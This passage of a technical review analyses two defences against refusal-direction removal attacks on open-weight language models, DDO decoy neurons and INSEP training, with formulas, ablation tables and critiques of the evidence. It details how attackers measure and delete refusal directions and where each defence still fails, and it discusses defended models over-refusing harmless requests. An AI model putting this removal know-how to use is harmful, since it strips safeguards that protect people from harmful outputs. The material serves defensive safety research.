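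$$\text{output} = \text{silu}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \text{silu}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 for very negative numbers to 1 for large positive ones, so the neuron is nearly off when the gate reading is very negative.

In each chosen layer, DDO takes the neuron with the shortest output vector, which normally contributes little to the residual stream. It points both reading vectors along the refusal direction, setting $\mathbf{g} = \beta\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and $\mathbf{v} = \hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The new output vector is $s\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. If $a = \hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the strength of the refusal signal in the neuron's input, the neuron now writes

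$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,\mathbf{u}$$

The researchers used $\beta = 1.3$ on Llama-3-8B, which makes $\beta a^2\sigma(\beta a)$ equal to 20.7 when $a = 4$, 4.8 when $a = 2$ and 0.4 when $a = -2$. Doubling a positive refusal signal therefore makes the decoy about four times as large, while a negative signal produces almost no decoy. A harmless request with a fairly strong positive signal would still produce a decoy, because the neuron has no threshold below which it stays off.

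Overwriting a neuron damages some models too much. After overwriting, Gemma 2 9B failed a basic check for coherent answers, and Mistral-7B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 58% to 3%. For these models and Qwen3-8B, DDO instead adds the new vectors to the neuron's old ones. The formula for $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is then only approximate, because the old and new readings also multiply each other. Adding works poorly on other models. On GLM-4 9B, it left attack success at 48%, compared with 2% for overwriting. The researchers found no rule for predicting which option will work, so they try both.

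### Placing decoys before the layers that cause refusal

A decoy can disturb the computation it is meant to protect. To find which layers cause refusals in each model, Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time and checked the responses to 16 harmful prompts. They counted a layer as causing refusals if this lowered the refusal rate by more than 10 percentage points. Two changed answers would pass this threshold, so the test identifies these layers only roughly.

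In models whose refusals depend on a limited group of layers, decoys worked better when they began before that group. Gemma 2 9B refused 93% of harmful requests with early decoys, the same as without the defence, but only 68% with decoys inside the group. GLM-4 9B refused 96% and 72% respectively. On Qwen3-8B, one version of the removal attack succeeded 35% of the time against early decoys and 80% against decoys inside the group.

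The decoys may still overlap the refusal layers. In Llama-3-8B, the eight layers that cause refusals lie between layers 8 and 31, and the decoys span layers 6 to 14. In Yi-1.5-9B, 42 of the 48 layers affect refusals, which leaves little room for decoys before them. Placement mattered less in that model, probably because the other layers can make up for a disturbance in a few.

### The four losses

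DDO starts with random perpendicular directions and trains them by gradient descent. The two strengths, $\beta$ and $s$, come from a separate automated search. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$$

where $\lambda$ varies by model and each term has a different purpose:

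- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ makes refusals likely on harmful prompts.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the KL divergence between the defended and original models on harmless prompts.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}}$ simulates an attack. The training code measures the difference in means on the current defended model, deletes it, and penalises any resulting change in the model's output probabilities.
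- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$ makes the answer to a harmful request more likely to start with "I", "Sorry" or "cannot" than with "Sure" or "Here".

Like DDO, ReFAT and ART simulate the attack during training, but they train the whole model or an adapter spread through it, while DDO changes only the directions of its decoys. After each step, the training code makes the decoys perpendicular to the refusal direction again and resets each one's length to 1.

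The first-token loss prevents a particular failure. Without it, the decoys could satisfy the other losses with an answer that opens with "Sure, I'd be happy to" and then changes to a refusal. A model that opens this way may well continue into a harmful answer. If $z_{\text{refuse}}$ and $z_{\text{comply}}$ are the highest scores the model gives to any opening word of each kind, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} = \max\big(0,\; z_{\text{comply}} - z_{\text{refuse}}\big)$$

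A score of 7 for "Sure" and 5 for "I" gives a loss of 2. Once "I" has the higher score, the loss is zero.

### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the directions the attacker measures and deletes can match the refusal directions. They score the match by an overlap that ranges from 0, if the deleted directions are all perpendicular to the refusal directions, to 1, if the two sets share a direction.

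Their theorem covers attackers who delete several directions at once. Such an attacker takes many differences between harmful and harmless activations, stacks them in a matrix, and deletes the $k$ directions that account for most of their size. Let $\sigma_k$ be the strength of the $k$-th strongest decoy direction in those differences, $\rho$ the size of everything else in them, and $\rho_R$ the size of the part that belongs to refusal. If the decoys are perpendicular to every refusal direction and $\sigma_k$ is greater than $\rho$, then

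$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_k - \rho}$$

A strong decoy makes the right-hand side small. An attacker who uses the ordinary difference in means deletes one direction, so $k = 1$. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 units along the refusal direction and 10 along the decoy, and by nothing else. The bound is 2/(10 − 2) = 0.25. The exact overlap is the refusal part of the measured difference divided by its full length:

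$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2}} = \frac{2}{10.2} = 0.196$$

The real decoys can misdirect the attacker's estimate even more. In the middle target layers examined in Qwen3, Mistral and Yi, the cosine similarity between the original refusal direction and the one the attacker measured was between −0.05 and 0.05. In one of Yi's later layers, it was about 0.09.

Collecting more prompts doesn't help the attacker much either. Attack success on the defended Llama-3-8B stayed between 6 and 12% as the number of prompts in each class rose from 32 to 1,024. We would expect this if the decoy moves the true averages, since more prompts only reduce the random error in the attacker's estimates of them.

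### Whether refusal survives the removal

A small overlap does not prove that the refusal signal survives. The calculations below are not in the paper but follow from the formulas. They continue the example in which each activation has two numbers, the first along the refusal direction and the second along the decoy. Harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful requests average (2, 10).

The attacker measures the unit direction (0.196, 0.981). An average harmful request has a component of 10.2 along it, and deleting that leaves

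$$(2, 10) - 10.2\times(0.196, 0.981) = (0, 0)$$

The whole refusal signal is gone even though the overlap is only 0.196, because deleting a difference in means makes the two averages equal no matter how large the decoy is.

The result is very different if the decoy stays silent. The activation is then (2, 0), and its component along the measured direction is only 0.39. Deleting that leaves (1.92, −0.38), so about 96% of the refusal component survives. For a harmful request with 2 units of refusal signal, the outcome depends on how strong the decoy is on that particular request:

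| Decoy on this request | Refusal component after removal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 (the average) | 0 |
| 20 | −1.92 |

A decoy stronger than average does harm because removal then pushes the activation past the average for harmless requests. The defence therefore has to vary the decoy from request to request, or keep it inactive when the model needs the refusal signal.

The curved gate makes the ratio of decoy to refusal signal vary somewhat between requests. Suppose half the harmful requests have a refusal signal of 1 and half have 3. A linear decoy that is always five times the signal gives (signal, decoy) pairs of (1, 5) and (3, 15). Both pairs lie along the measured direction, so deleting that direction removes them completely. A decoy that is twice the square of the signal gives (1, 2) and (3, 18), with the same average of (2, 10). Deletion now leaves refusal components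 of 0.58 and −0.58. Later layers could still use this difference, but the requests that originally had the stronger refusal signal now have a weaker one than harmless requests do. The gate is therefore unlikely to preserve refusal by itself.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a decoy that grows in direct proportion to the refusal signal, and the result was consistent with the linear case. Removal still succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-3-8B once the attacker measured the direction on the defended model.

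Later layers have to contribute the rest. Suppose removal has reduced the average harmful activation to (0, 0), and a later layer without a decoy neuron detects the harm from other information and writes 2 new units of refusal signal. The attacker measured a difference of (4, 10) at that layer in the intact model, so the projection there deletes mostly the decoy direction and leaves 1.72 of the 2 new units. In an undefended model, the attacker would have measured the refusal direction itself and deleted the new signal completely.

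This could explain why early placement helps. In the intact model, the decoy distorts the measurement in later layers. But once the attack deletes the signal that triggers the decoy, the decoy no longer cancels what those layers write. In the example, though, the model ends up with 1.72 units instead of its normal 4. Whether it still refuses depends on how much signal its last layers need, which the overlap bound doesn't cover.

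The bound also assumes that the decoys are perpendicular to every direction that causes refusal. DDO makes them perpendicular to only one estimated direction per layer, but Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal. Muhamed and colleagues separately derive a limit on attack success from the bound by assuming that compliance rises at most in proportion to the overlap, an assumption that only experiments can test.

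### Results under standard removal

The researchers averaged four versions of the attack, combining two sets of harmful requests with two choices of where to delete the direction. Three automated judges scored the answers. Each cell gives the rate without DDO and then with it:

| Model | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers after removal | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 0.4% | 85.1% → 1.8% | 94.8% → 91.6% |
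| Yi-1.5-9B | 27.0% → 5.0% | 84.9% → 5.0% | 98.0% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5% → 6.2% | 90.7% → 8.0% | 94.8% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% → 2.1% | 66.5% → 0% | 80.4% → 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% → 5.7% | 86.3% → 0% | 94.0% → 92.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 26.1% → 0.3% | 87.0% → 2.0% | 96.8% → 90.8% |

The last column covers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Attack success fell below 10% on all six models. The conference abstract by Muhamed and colleagues gives the starting rate as over 85%, but it was well below that on Gemma. The researchers also applied DDO to seven more models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 1 to 8% of requests to these models, as scored by a single judge, and MMLU scores fell by at most 1.4 points.

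After one round of removal, a version of Llama-3-8B with eight kinds of decoy answered none of the harmful requests. An attack can produce this result by breaking the model, but the model's score for conversation quality was 7.96 out of 10, slightly higher than before the attack, which is some evidence that it was not broken.

The Mistral result is less clear. In a separate test without any attack, a search for refusal phrases found them in 58% of the undefended model's responses to harmful requests and 18% of the defended model's. The undefended model also gave harmful answers to about 41% of requests, so refusals and harmful answers together make up nearly all its responses. For the defended model, they make up only about 24%. The rest might be refusals in unusual words, or evasive or useless answers. DDO could be protecting Mistral partly by spoiling its answers to harmful requests instead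 of keeping its refusals.

The defended Mistral and GLM-4 have the same MMLU and conversation scores as the undefended versions, to the last reported digit. This also needs an explanation, because GPT-4 assigned the conversation scores and exact matches on both models would be unlikely. On Llama-3-8B, by contrast, MMLU fell from 68.1 to 66.8 and conversation quality from 7.89 to 7.38.

One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences in the study. Tuning takes longer because the researchers ran 30 trials for each main model, 15 with overwritten neurons and 15 with added vectors. At two minutes per trial, that is about an hour per model, not counting evaluation.

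These results cover attackers who measure the refusal direction once, but attackers who measure it repeatedly or search over many edits succeed more often. Brugere and colleagues finished their benchmark before DDO appeared, so it doesn't independently test DDO.

### What each part contributes

The researchers removed one part of DDO at a time on Llama-3-8B and repeated the standard attack:

| Version | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
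|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Random decoy directions | 72.3% | 99.6% |
| Without the confusion loss | 43.2% | 82.0% |
| Without the first-token loss | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| Without the retention loss | 22.4% | 86.4% |
| Added to neurons instead of overwriting | 16.5% | 82.8% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Complete DDO | 1.8% | 91.6% |

The comparison with random decoys is the most informative. Every decoy direction has length 1, so training can change a decoy's direction but not its length. If $\beta$ and $s$ stayed the same, a random decoy would distort the measurement about as much as a trained one in the layer where the neuron writes it. But attack success was 70 points higher with random decoys, so a small overlap in that layer can't be the whole explanation. Muhamed and colleagues say the decoys must be trained to dominate the measured difference. That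 could happen in later layers, if they amplify some decoy directions and suppress others. Training might also find directions that make later layers write more refusal signal.

The rates without an attack support that second possibility. DDO reduced harmful answers from 27% to 5% on Yi and from 26.1% to 0.3% on GLM-4, which a decoy with no effect on behaviour would not have done. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for why DDO also helps against jailbreak prompts optimised by an automated search. On Llama, DDO reduced the success rate of these prompts from 27.7% to 1.7%. Jailbreaks that instead change the meaning of the request still succeeded 37.5% of the time, down from 55.1%.

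Random decoys did better in a second test, which tuned their settings for each model and used one version of the attack and one judge. Attack success was 2% on Yi and 10% on Qwen3-8B, but 18 to 53% on the other five models, including 42% on Llama-3-8B. Training the directions therefore seems necessary for reliable protection, though not on every model.

### Repairing over-refusal

DDO made Llama-3-8B refuse slightly more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. To fix this, the researchers collected harmless prompts that the defended model wrongly refused and measured a direction associated with those mistakes. They chose this direction to be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, then projected it out of the weights. Attackers use the same operation to remove refusals, but here the defender uses it to remove only the unwanted ones.

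The share of these requests that the model answered rose from 91.6% to 99.2%, higher than the undefended model's 94.8%. Attack success after standard removal fell slightly, from 1.8% to 1.0%. The repair seems to have separated mistaken refusals from correct ones quite well, at least on this model. The researchers fully tested the repair only on Llama. GLM-4 lost six points on the same test, and Yi lost more than four.

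### One strong decoy or several weaker ones

A single decoy direction protects against an attacker who deletes one direction, but an attacker who deletes two or more can remove the decoy and then reach the refusal signal. Adding more neurons in the same layer doesn't solve this if they all read $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, because their outputs rise and fall together and act as one combined decoy.

Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tested decoys with different readers. They divide the neurons into $K$ groups and turn each group's reading vector slightly away from the refusal direction:

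$$\mathbf{q}_j = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{z}_j}{\|\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{z}_j\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_j$ is a random vector perpendicular to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and $\gamma$ sets how far the reader turns. A group may now respond more to one request than to another, which produces several distinct decoy directions.

The total strength is limited, since large decoys disturb the model. If the squared strengths of all the decoy directions add up to at most $B^2$, the $k$-th strongest can't exceed

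$$\sigma_k \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{k}}$$

and it reaches that limit when the first $k$ share the total equally. With $B = 10$, a defender could have one decoy of strength 10 or four of strength 5. If everything else in the differences has size 2 and all of it is refusal signal, the overlap bound against an attacker who deletes one direction is 0.25 with the single decoy and 2/(5 − 2) = 0.67 with four. Four decoys keep that bound even if the attacker deletes four directions, while the single decoy gives no guarantee once the attacker deletes two.

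Using different readers made the decoys more even in strength, but they were still uneven. With four neurons per layer, the strongest decoy direction was 145 times as strong as the second when the neurons shared one reader, and 15 times as strong with four different readers. The strongest direction also shrank to about a quarter of its size under the shared reader without a matching increase in the others, so the total was much smaller. The theorem assumes a fixed total, so this experiment is an imperfect test of it.

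The paper's appendices report two sets of results for attackers who delete several directions from the defended Llama-3-8B. For 16 directions and one decoy neuron, one set gives an attack success rate of 39% and the other gives 5%. The two models are different. The 39% comes from the main version of DDO, whose neuron reads the exact refusal direction. The 5% comes from the experiment with altered readers, where even the version with one neuron reads a slightly different direction:

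| Directions deleted | Main version | 1 altered reader | 2 altered readers | 4 altered readers | 8 altered readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 21% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 29% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 16 | 39% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 32 | 79% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The main version's protection weakens as the attacker deletes more directions, as the theory predicts. When the attacker deletes 32, the attack succeeds almost as often as it does against the undefended model, where it succeeds on 80% of requests.

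The results with altered readers are harder to explain. The model with one altered reader should also have only one strong decoy, but it withstood the deletion of 16 directions far better than the main version did. Attack success against it fell from 10% to 1% when the attacker deleted a second direction along with the first. Deleting more directions may have damaged the model so much that its answers were useless, and useless answers would count as safe. This can't be checked because the researchers report no measure of answer quality for these attacks.

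The researchers see the trade-off in the rise from 10% to 27% when one direction is deleted and the fall from 5% to 2% when 16 are. The rise fits the theory, although eight readers then did better than two or four. If this test used 100 requests, as some of the paper's other tests did, the fall would be only three requests. Most of the improvement over the main version's 39% came from altering the single reader, before the researchers added any others. The trade-off is mathematically sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that several decoys protect a real model better than one.

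### Finding the decoy neurons

An attacker who knows about DDO could also try to disable the decoys before measuring the refusal direction. The researchers tested three ways of searching for the edited neurons in Llama-3-8B. For each, they disabled between 1 and 32 suspected neurons in each edited layer, then ran one version of the standard attack. The attack success rates were 12 to 17% with two of the search methods and 4 to 7% with the third.

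These rates are surprisingly low. One of the more successful searches looks for a pattern that the decoy neurons have by construction. The researchers describe ways to disguise this pattern but did not use them in any of the models they tested, so the search should find the decoys easily. Disabling them should return the model almost to its undefended state, in which this attack succeeds 80% of the time. Perhaps the attack kept using a direction measured while the decoys were still active, or perhaps the search missed some of them. The paper doesn't report which neurons each search found. Until someone repeats the test and measures the direction again after disabling the decoys, the test is weak evidence that DDO is hard to undo.

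## Reducing the difference the estimate relies on: INSEP

Whereas DDO hides the refusal signal behind a larger one, INSEP (Brugere et al., 2026) trains the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means. If the two classes hardly differ in that direction, deleting it should remove little that the model needs. The model still has to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so training must make that decision depend on something the attacker's estimate doesn't capture.

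The method trains a low-rank adapter for 150 steps on the matrices that write to the residual stream, and leaves the original weights frozen.

### One training step

Each step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, drawn at random. The training code runs the current model on all of them and records the activations at the last token of each prompt.

It then looks for the prompts that are easiest to tell apart, since these give an attacker the clearest estimate. For any 256 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate the harmful from the harmless perfectly, so the code fixes one axis before it compares prompts. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening, and takes the axis along which the harmful activations lie farthest from the harmless average. Using each prompt's value on that axis, the code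 selects the 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts that together have the highest separability.

The most extreme prompts don't always give the highest separability. Suppose four harmful prompts have the values 2, 5, 6 and 9, four harmless ones have −1, 0, 1 and 4, and the code must select two of each. Choosing 6 and 9 against −1 and 0 gives a gap of 8 between the means and variances of 2.25 and 0.25, so separability is 64/2.5 = 25.6. Replacing 6 and 9 with 5 and 6 narrows the gap to 6 but raises separability to 36/0.5 = 72, because the harmful values are closer together. Brugere and colleagues argue that the best choice from each class is always a run of neighbouring values. With 128 prompts per class, this reduces the options in each class from about 10³⁷ subsets to 65 runs, which leaves 4,225 combinations to check.

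Finally, the code measures the difference in means on the selected prompts at every layer $\ell$ and computes the separability $d_\ell$ along it. The quantity to reduce is the average over the $w$ layers with the highest values:

$$d(\theta) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{\ell\,\in\,\text{top } w} d_\ell(\theta)$$

By default $w = 1$, so each step works on the layer that currently separates the classes best. The next step measures the direction again, as an attacker would.

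### The full loss

A model could lower its separability by losing the distinction altogether and treating every request alike. Three further terms are there to prevent this. With $\theta$ for the adapter's weights and $\theta_0$ for their values before training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_d\,\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{C}(\theta) + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{P}(\theta)$$

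| Weight | Default | What a higher value favours |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_d$ | 4 | Less separation between harmful and harmless requests |
| $\lambda_r$ | 4 | Refusing harmful requests in the original model's words |
| $\lambda_c$ | 2 | Answering harmless requests as the original model did |
| $\lambda_p$ | 2 | Refusing even after an opening that agrees to help |

Dividing by the starting separability puts the first term on a similar scale to the others. If separability falls to a quarter of its original value, that term falls from 4 to 1. The other three terms are high when the model is unlikely to write the target answer.

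The targets come from the original model. The researchers record its replies once and keep only the harmful requests it refused and the harmless ones it answered, so training doesn't reinforce its mistakes. For the prefilling term, the code puts one of 86 agreeable openings, such as "Sure, here is", in front of the refusal. It draws a new opening for every prompt at every step.

### How a model can refuse when the averages nearly match

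Two classes can overlap along the difference in means and still be easy to tell apart along another direction. Suppose harmless activations average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (0.2, 0.1). In both classes, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.01. The difference in means points mostly along the noisy first number, and separability along it is about 0.03. Along the second number, separability is 0.1²/(0.01² + 0.01²) = 50. A later layer that used the second number could identify harmful requests almost perfectly.

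This example only partly resolves the paradox, because the attacker then deletes the difference in means. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the class averages are equal. A linear classifier gives an activation $\mathbf{x}$ the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$, so a class with average activation $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ has an average score of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + b$, and classes with equal averages have equal average scores. Deleting the difference in means makes the averages equal. In the example, it also mixes noise from the first number into the second, which ruins the precise signal there.

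Refusal removal is therefore a kind of concept erasure, which deletes a concept from a model's activations, for instance to stop a classifier from using gender. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting the direction is the smallest edit that erases a concept if the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction. LEACE finds the smallest edit even when those conditions don't hold, by accounting for how the activations actually vary.

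If a developer erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests from a model, an attacker would have nothing to measure, but the model would probably stop refusing too. Erasing a concept that a model relies on can make its predictions much worse. When Belrose and colleagues erased the linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

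INSEP has to leave the model some usable distinction, which could be nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that erasing linear information doesn't make activations independent of the concept, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover it. The burglary and malware requests in the ReFAT discussion would be such a case, because their opposite shifts cancel in the average. Belrose and colleagues suggested that a network trained under an erasure constraint might get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. They were concerned that the model would keep using a concept it should have lost, but a defender using INSEP would welcome this.

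The distinction could also survive at another token position. INSEP reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt, which is part of the chat template, the fixed markers around the user's text. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared that token with the last token of the user's request in three chat models. Activations at the template token grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse, while those at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one.

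The two positions also gave different directions. After harmless requests, the researchers asked the models whether the request could cause harm. Adding the direction from the end of the request tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. An INSEP model could therefore still detect harm in the user's text through its attention steps after an attacker deleted the direction measured at the last token, but nobody has tested this.

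### Where the distinction goes

Brugere and colleagues measured the change most closely on Llama-3.2-1B. They estimated directions at layer 8 from 864 prompts per class and tested them on other prompts. The best linear direction in this table takes the scatter of the activations into account, as whitening does, and the harm scores run from 0 to 1:

| Measurement | Original model | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
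| Squared distance between the averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUROC along the difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUROC along the best linear direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after removing the difference in means | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after removing the best linear direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

In the defended model, the difference in means separates the two classes no better than chance. A linear classifier can still tell them apart almost perfectly along another direction, but deleting that direction doesn't stop the refusals either, probably because it mainly reflects the prompts' subject matter. Similarly, Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model, did the most damage at layer 11, although earlier work had found that classifiers read this information best in earlier layers.

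Training reduced separability by moving the averages together and scattering the activations more widely. In a separate study with four training runs, the gap along the difference in means fell from 2.13 to 0.09 after 150 steps, while the standard deviation within each class rose from 0.39 to 1.33. We would expect wider scatter if training had moved different harmful requests in opposite directions, but other changes could also cause it.

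INSEP seems to weaken the linear distinction between the classes in general, and the difference in means most of all. The paper's claim that it removes separability only along the axis attackers estimate is too strong. In the same four runs, the distance between the classes under the best linear classifier fell from 18.6 standard deviations to 4.7, and to 2.7 after 900 steps. AUROC barely changes during the first decline, because it is above 0.999 at both 18.6 and 4.7 if the classes are bell-shaped.

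An attacker can still measure a fairly consistent direction in the defended models. Estimates from separate sets of 300 prompts per class had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0.99 on the original model. Unrelated directions in a space this large would score close to 0. Random error in the estimate is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that refusals survive. More probably, the remaining direction has little control over refusal. These measurements identify two directions that the defended model can lose and still refuse, but they don't locate the signal it now uses.

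### What each part of the training contributes

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B with one or two parts of the method missing, using three training runs for each version. The first three columns of numbers are harm scores, and the edit search is the automated kind described earlier:

| Version | Difference in means removed | Edit search | Prefilling | Harmless requests refused | Replies that address the question |
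|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 5.1% | 98.7% |
| Complete INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 6.7% | 99.5% |
| Random choice of prompts and layers | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 6.6% | 98.6% |
| No refusal term | 0.263 | 0.156 | 0.008 | 6.3% | 98.5% |
| No prefilling term | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.062 | 5.9% | 98.9% |
| No separability term | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 4.8% | 99.2% |
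| No separability term, random choice | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.009 | 5.4% | 99.4% |
| No compliance term | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 29.2% | 57.7% |

The version with no separability term and randomly chosen prompts and layers trains only on refusals, prefilled refusals and helpful answers. It reduced harm from 0.801 to 0.430 after the refusal signal was removed, about half of the full method's improvement. Reducing separability seems to account for most of the other half, and choosing the most separable prompts and layers adds little.

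The prefilling term also helped against removal. Leaving it out raised harm after removal from 0.052 to 0.270. In the DeepRefusal study, however, training on refusals after harmful openings gave almost no protection from removal. Perhaps such training becomes more useful once the refusal direction is less important. The prefilling term also trains refusals, which may explain why the model could do without the ordinary refusal term with similar drawbacks.

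Without the compliance term, the model had the lowest harm score after the refusal signal was removed, but only because it had become much less useful. It refused 29% of harmless requests, and barely more than half of its replies addressed the question. Its MMLU accuracy was still 68%, compared with 78% for the complete version, so testing only harm and general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

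The loss also has no stopping point. Two small samples always differ slightly by chance, so training can keep adjusting layers where no real difference remains. The researchers tried a variant that shuffles the labels 50 times to estimate how much separability would arise by chance, then skips layers near that level. It did about as well as the standard method on Qwen2.5-7B but worse on Mistral-7B, so they left it out of the default settings.

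### The training prompts

INSEP can only reduce differences that its training prompts reveal. The basic harmful set has 1,627 prompts from three public collections, 91% of them from BeaverTails. The researchers expanded it to 5,056 by paraphrasing the prompts and by translating them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back. They kept a new version only if one model rated it equivalent to the original and a safety classifier still marked it unsafe. The harmless prompts are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, most of them far from any harmful topic.

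The expansion made little difference on Llama-3.2-1B, changing average harm by less than 0.01 with either method of selecting prompts. A much larger collection, WildJailbreak, with about 50,000 prompts per class, gave similar harm scores but more over-refusal. Models trained with it answered 77 to 84% of a difficult set of harmless requests, compared with 88 to 90% for models trained on the smaller sets. These comparisons don't rule out a benefit from diversity, because all the attacks used much the same sources as the training.

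To check this, the researchers estimated the direction on a defended Llama-3.2-1B from CatQA, a set of harmful questions that INSEP's training doesn't use. The classes became somewhat easier to tell apart along the estimated direction, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.488. But removing this direction produced a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

This is good evidence that INSEP did more than fit its training prompts, but it comes from one small model and one other source. An attacker could also measure the direction in another language, which worked well in Wang and colleagues' tests on undefended models. INSEP's translated prompts may not protect against this because they end up back in English.

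### Measuring at other token positions

Attackers can also read activations at a position that INSEP didn't train on. Brugere and colleagues tried the last five tokens of the prompt on Llama-3.2-1B, removing the difference in means measured at each:

| Token position | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Last (trained) | 0.453 | 0.039 |
| Second to last | 0.763 | 0.128 |
| Third to last | 0.290 | 0.027 |
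| Fourth to last | 0.683 | 0.093 |
| Fifth to last | 0.498 | 0.058 |

Harm stayed low at the untrained positions but was more than three times as high at the second-to-last token as at the last. A stronger attacker, who could choose the position, the layer and one of three ways to remove directions, raised harm to 0.328, compared with 0.795 on the undefended model.

Training INSEP at all five positions lowered the stronger attacker's result to 0.133, but took 500 training steps instead of 150. However, all five tokens come after the user's text, and the tests leave out the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signal of harm. They also found that adding that signal can cause refusals, so deleting it might prevent some.

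### Attacks that remain untested

INSEP reduces separability along one direction at a time, but refusal may depend on several. Repeating the process lets training reach different directions in turn, but the loss never reduces separability along several at once. Brugere and colleagues think their method could be extended to do this, but they have not tried it. On four of the eight models in their benchmark, the most damaging attack on INSEP was one that deletes several local directions.

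Joad and colleagues give a further reason to examine more than the average difference. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features but also used more specialised ones. The difference in means combines all of these into a single vector, so INSEP could shrink that vector while individual features remained strong enough for an attacker to find.

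A nonlinear estimate might find them, along with any signal that training has hidden from averages. The researchers know of no attack that turns such an estimate into a permanent weight edit, but they expect one to appear eventually. One existing method finds refusal features with a sparse autoencoder, but it changes activations while the model runs.

INSEP also offers no protection from harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps, the defended Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. Every other defence tested also scored within 0.07 of the undefended model.

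The most important missing test is against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. This attacker searches for any direction that changes the model's answers, so the averages don't have to differ. Coalson and Hong's tests of DeepRefusal showed that such a direction can work where the difference in means fails. INSEP is designed specifically to spoil the difference in means, so a good result against that estimate is even weaker evidence that it would resist an optimised direction.

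## What happens when the attacker measures again

An attacker who holds a model's weights can measure its refusal direction as often as they like, so a defence that spoils the first measurement may still fail at the second. Muhamed and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with three attackers, none of whom trains the model further:

- The first attacker may measure the defended model once and delete what they find. Most of the tests described so far used this standard removal.
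- The second may measure again after each deletion, for up to eight rounds, and stop after whichever round suits them best.
- The third may run an automated edit search over 200 edits to the weights and keep the most successful one.

### Why moving the signal isn't enough

The simplest disguise moves the refusal signal to a new direction. This defeats an attacker who reuses a direction measured on the original model, but not one who measures the defended model. Suppose the defence multiplies every activation by a fixed matrix $M$. The averages change in the same way, so the difference in means becomes

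$$M\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - M\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}} = M\mathbf{r}$$

An attacker who measures again finds exactly the direction to which the defence moved the signal. If the defence rotates a signal of length 5 by 60 degrees, deleting the original direction removes a component of 5 × cos 60° = 2.5 and leaves one of 5 × sin 60° = 4.33, which is 87% of the signal's length. Deleting the newly measured direction removes the whole signal.

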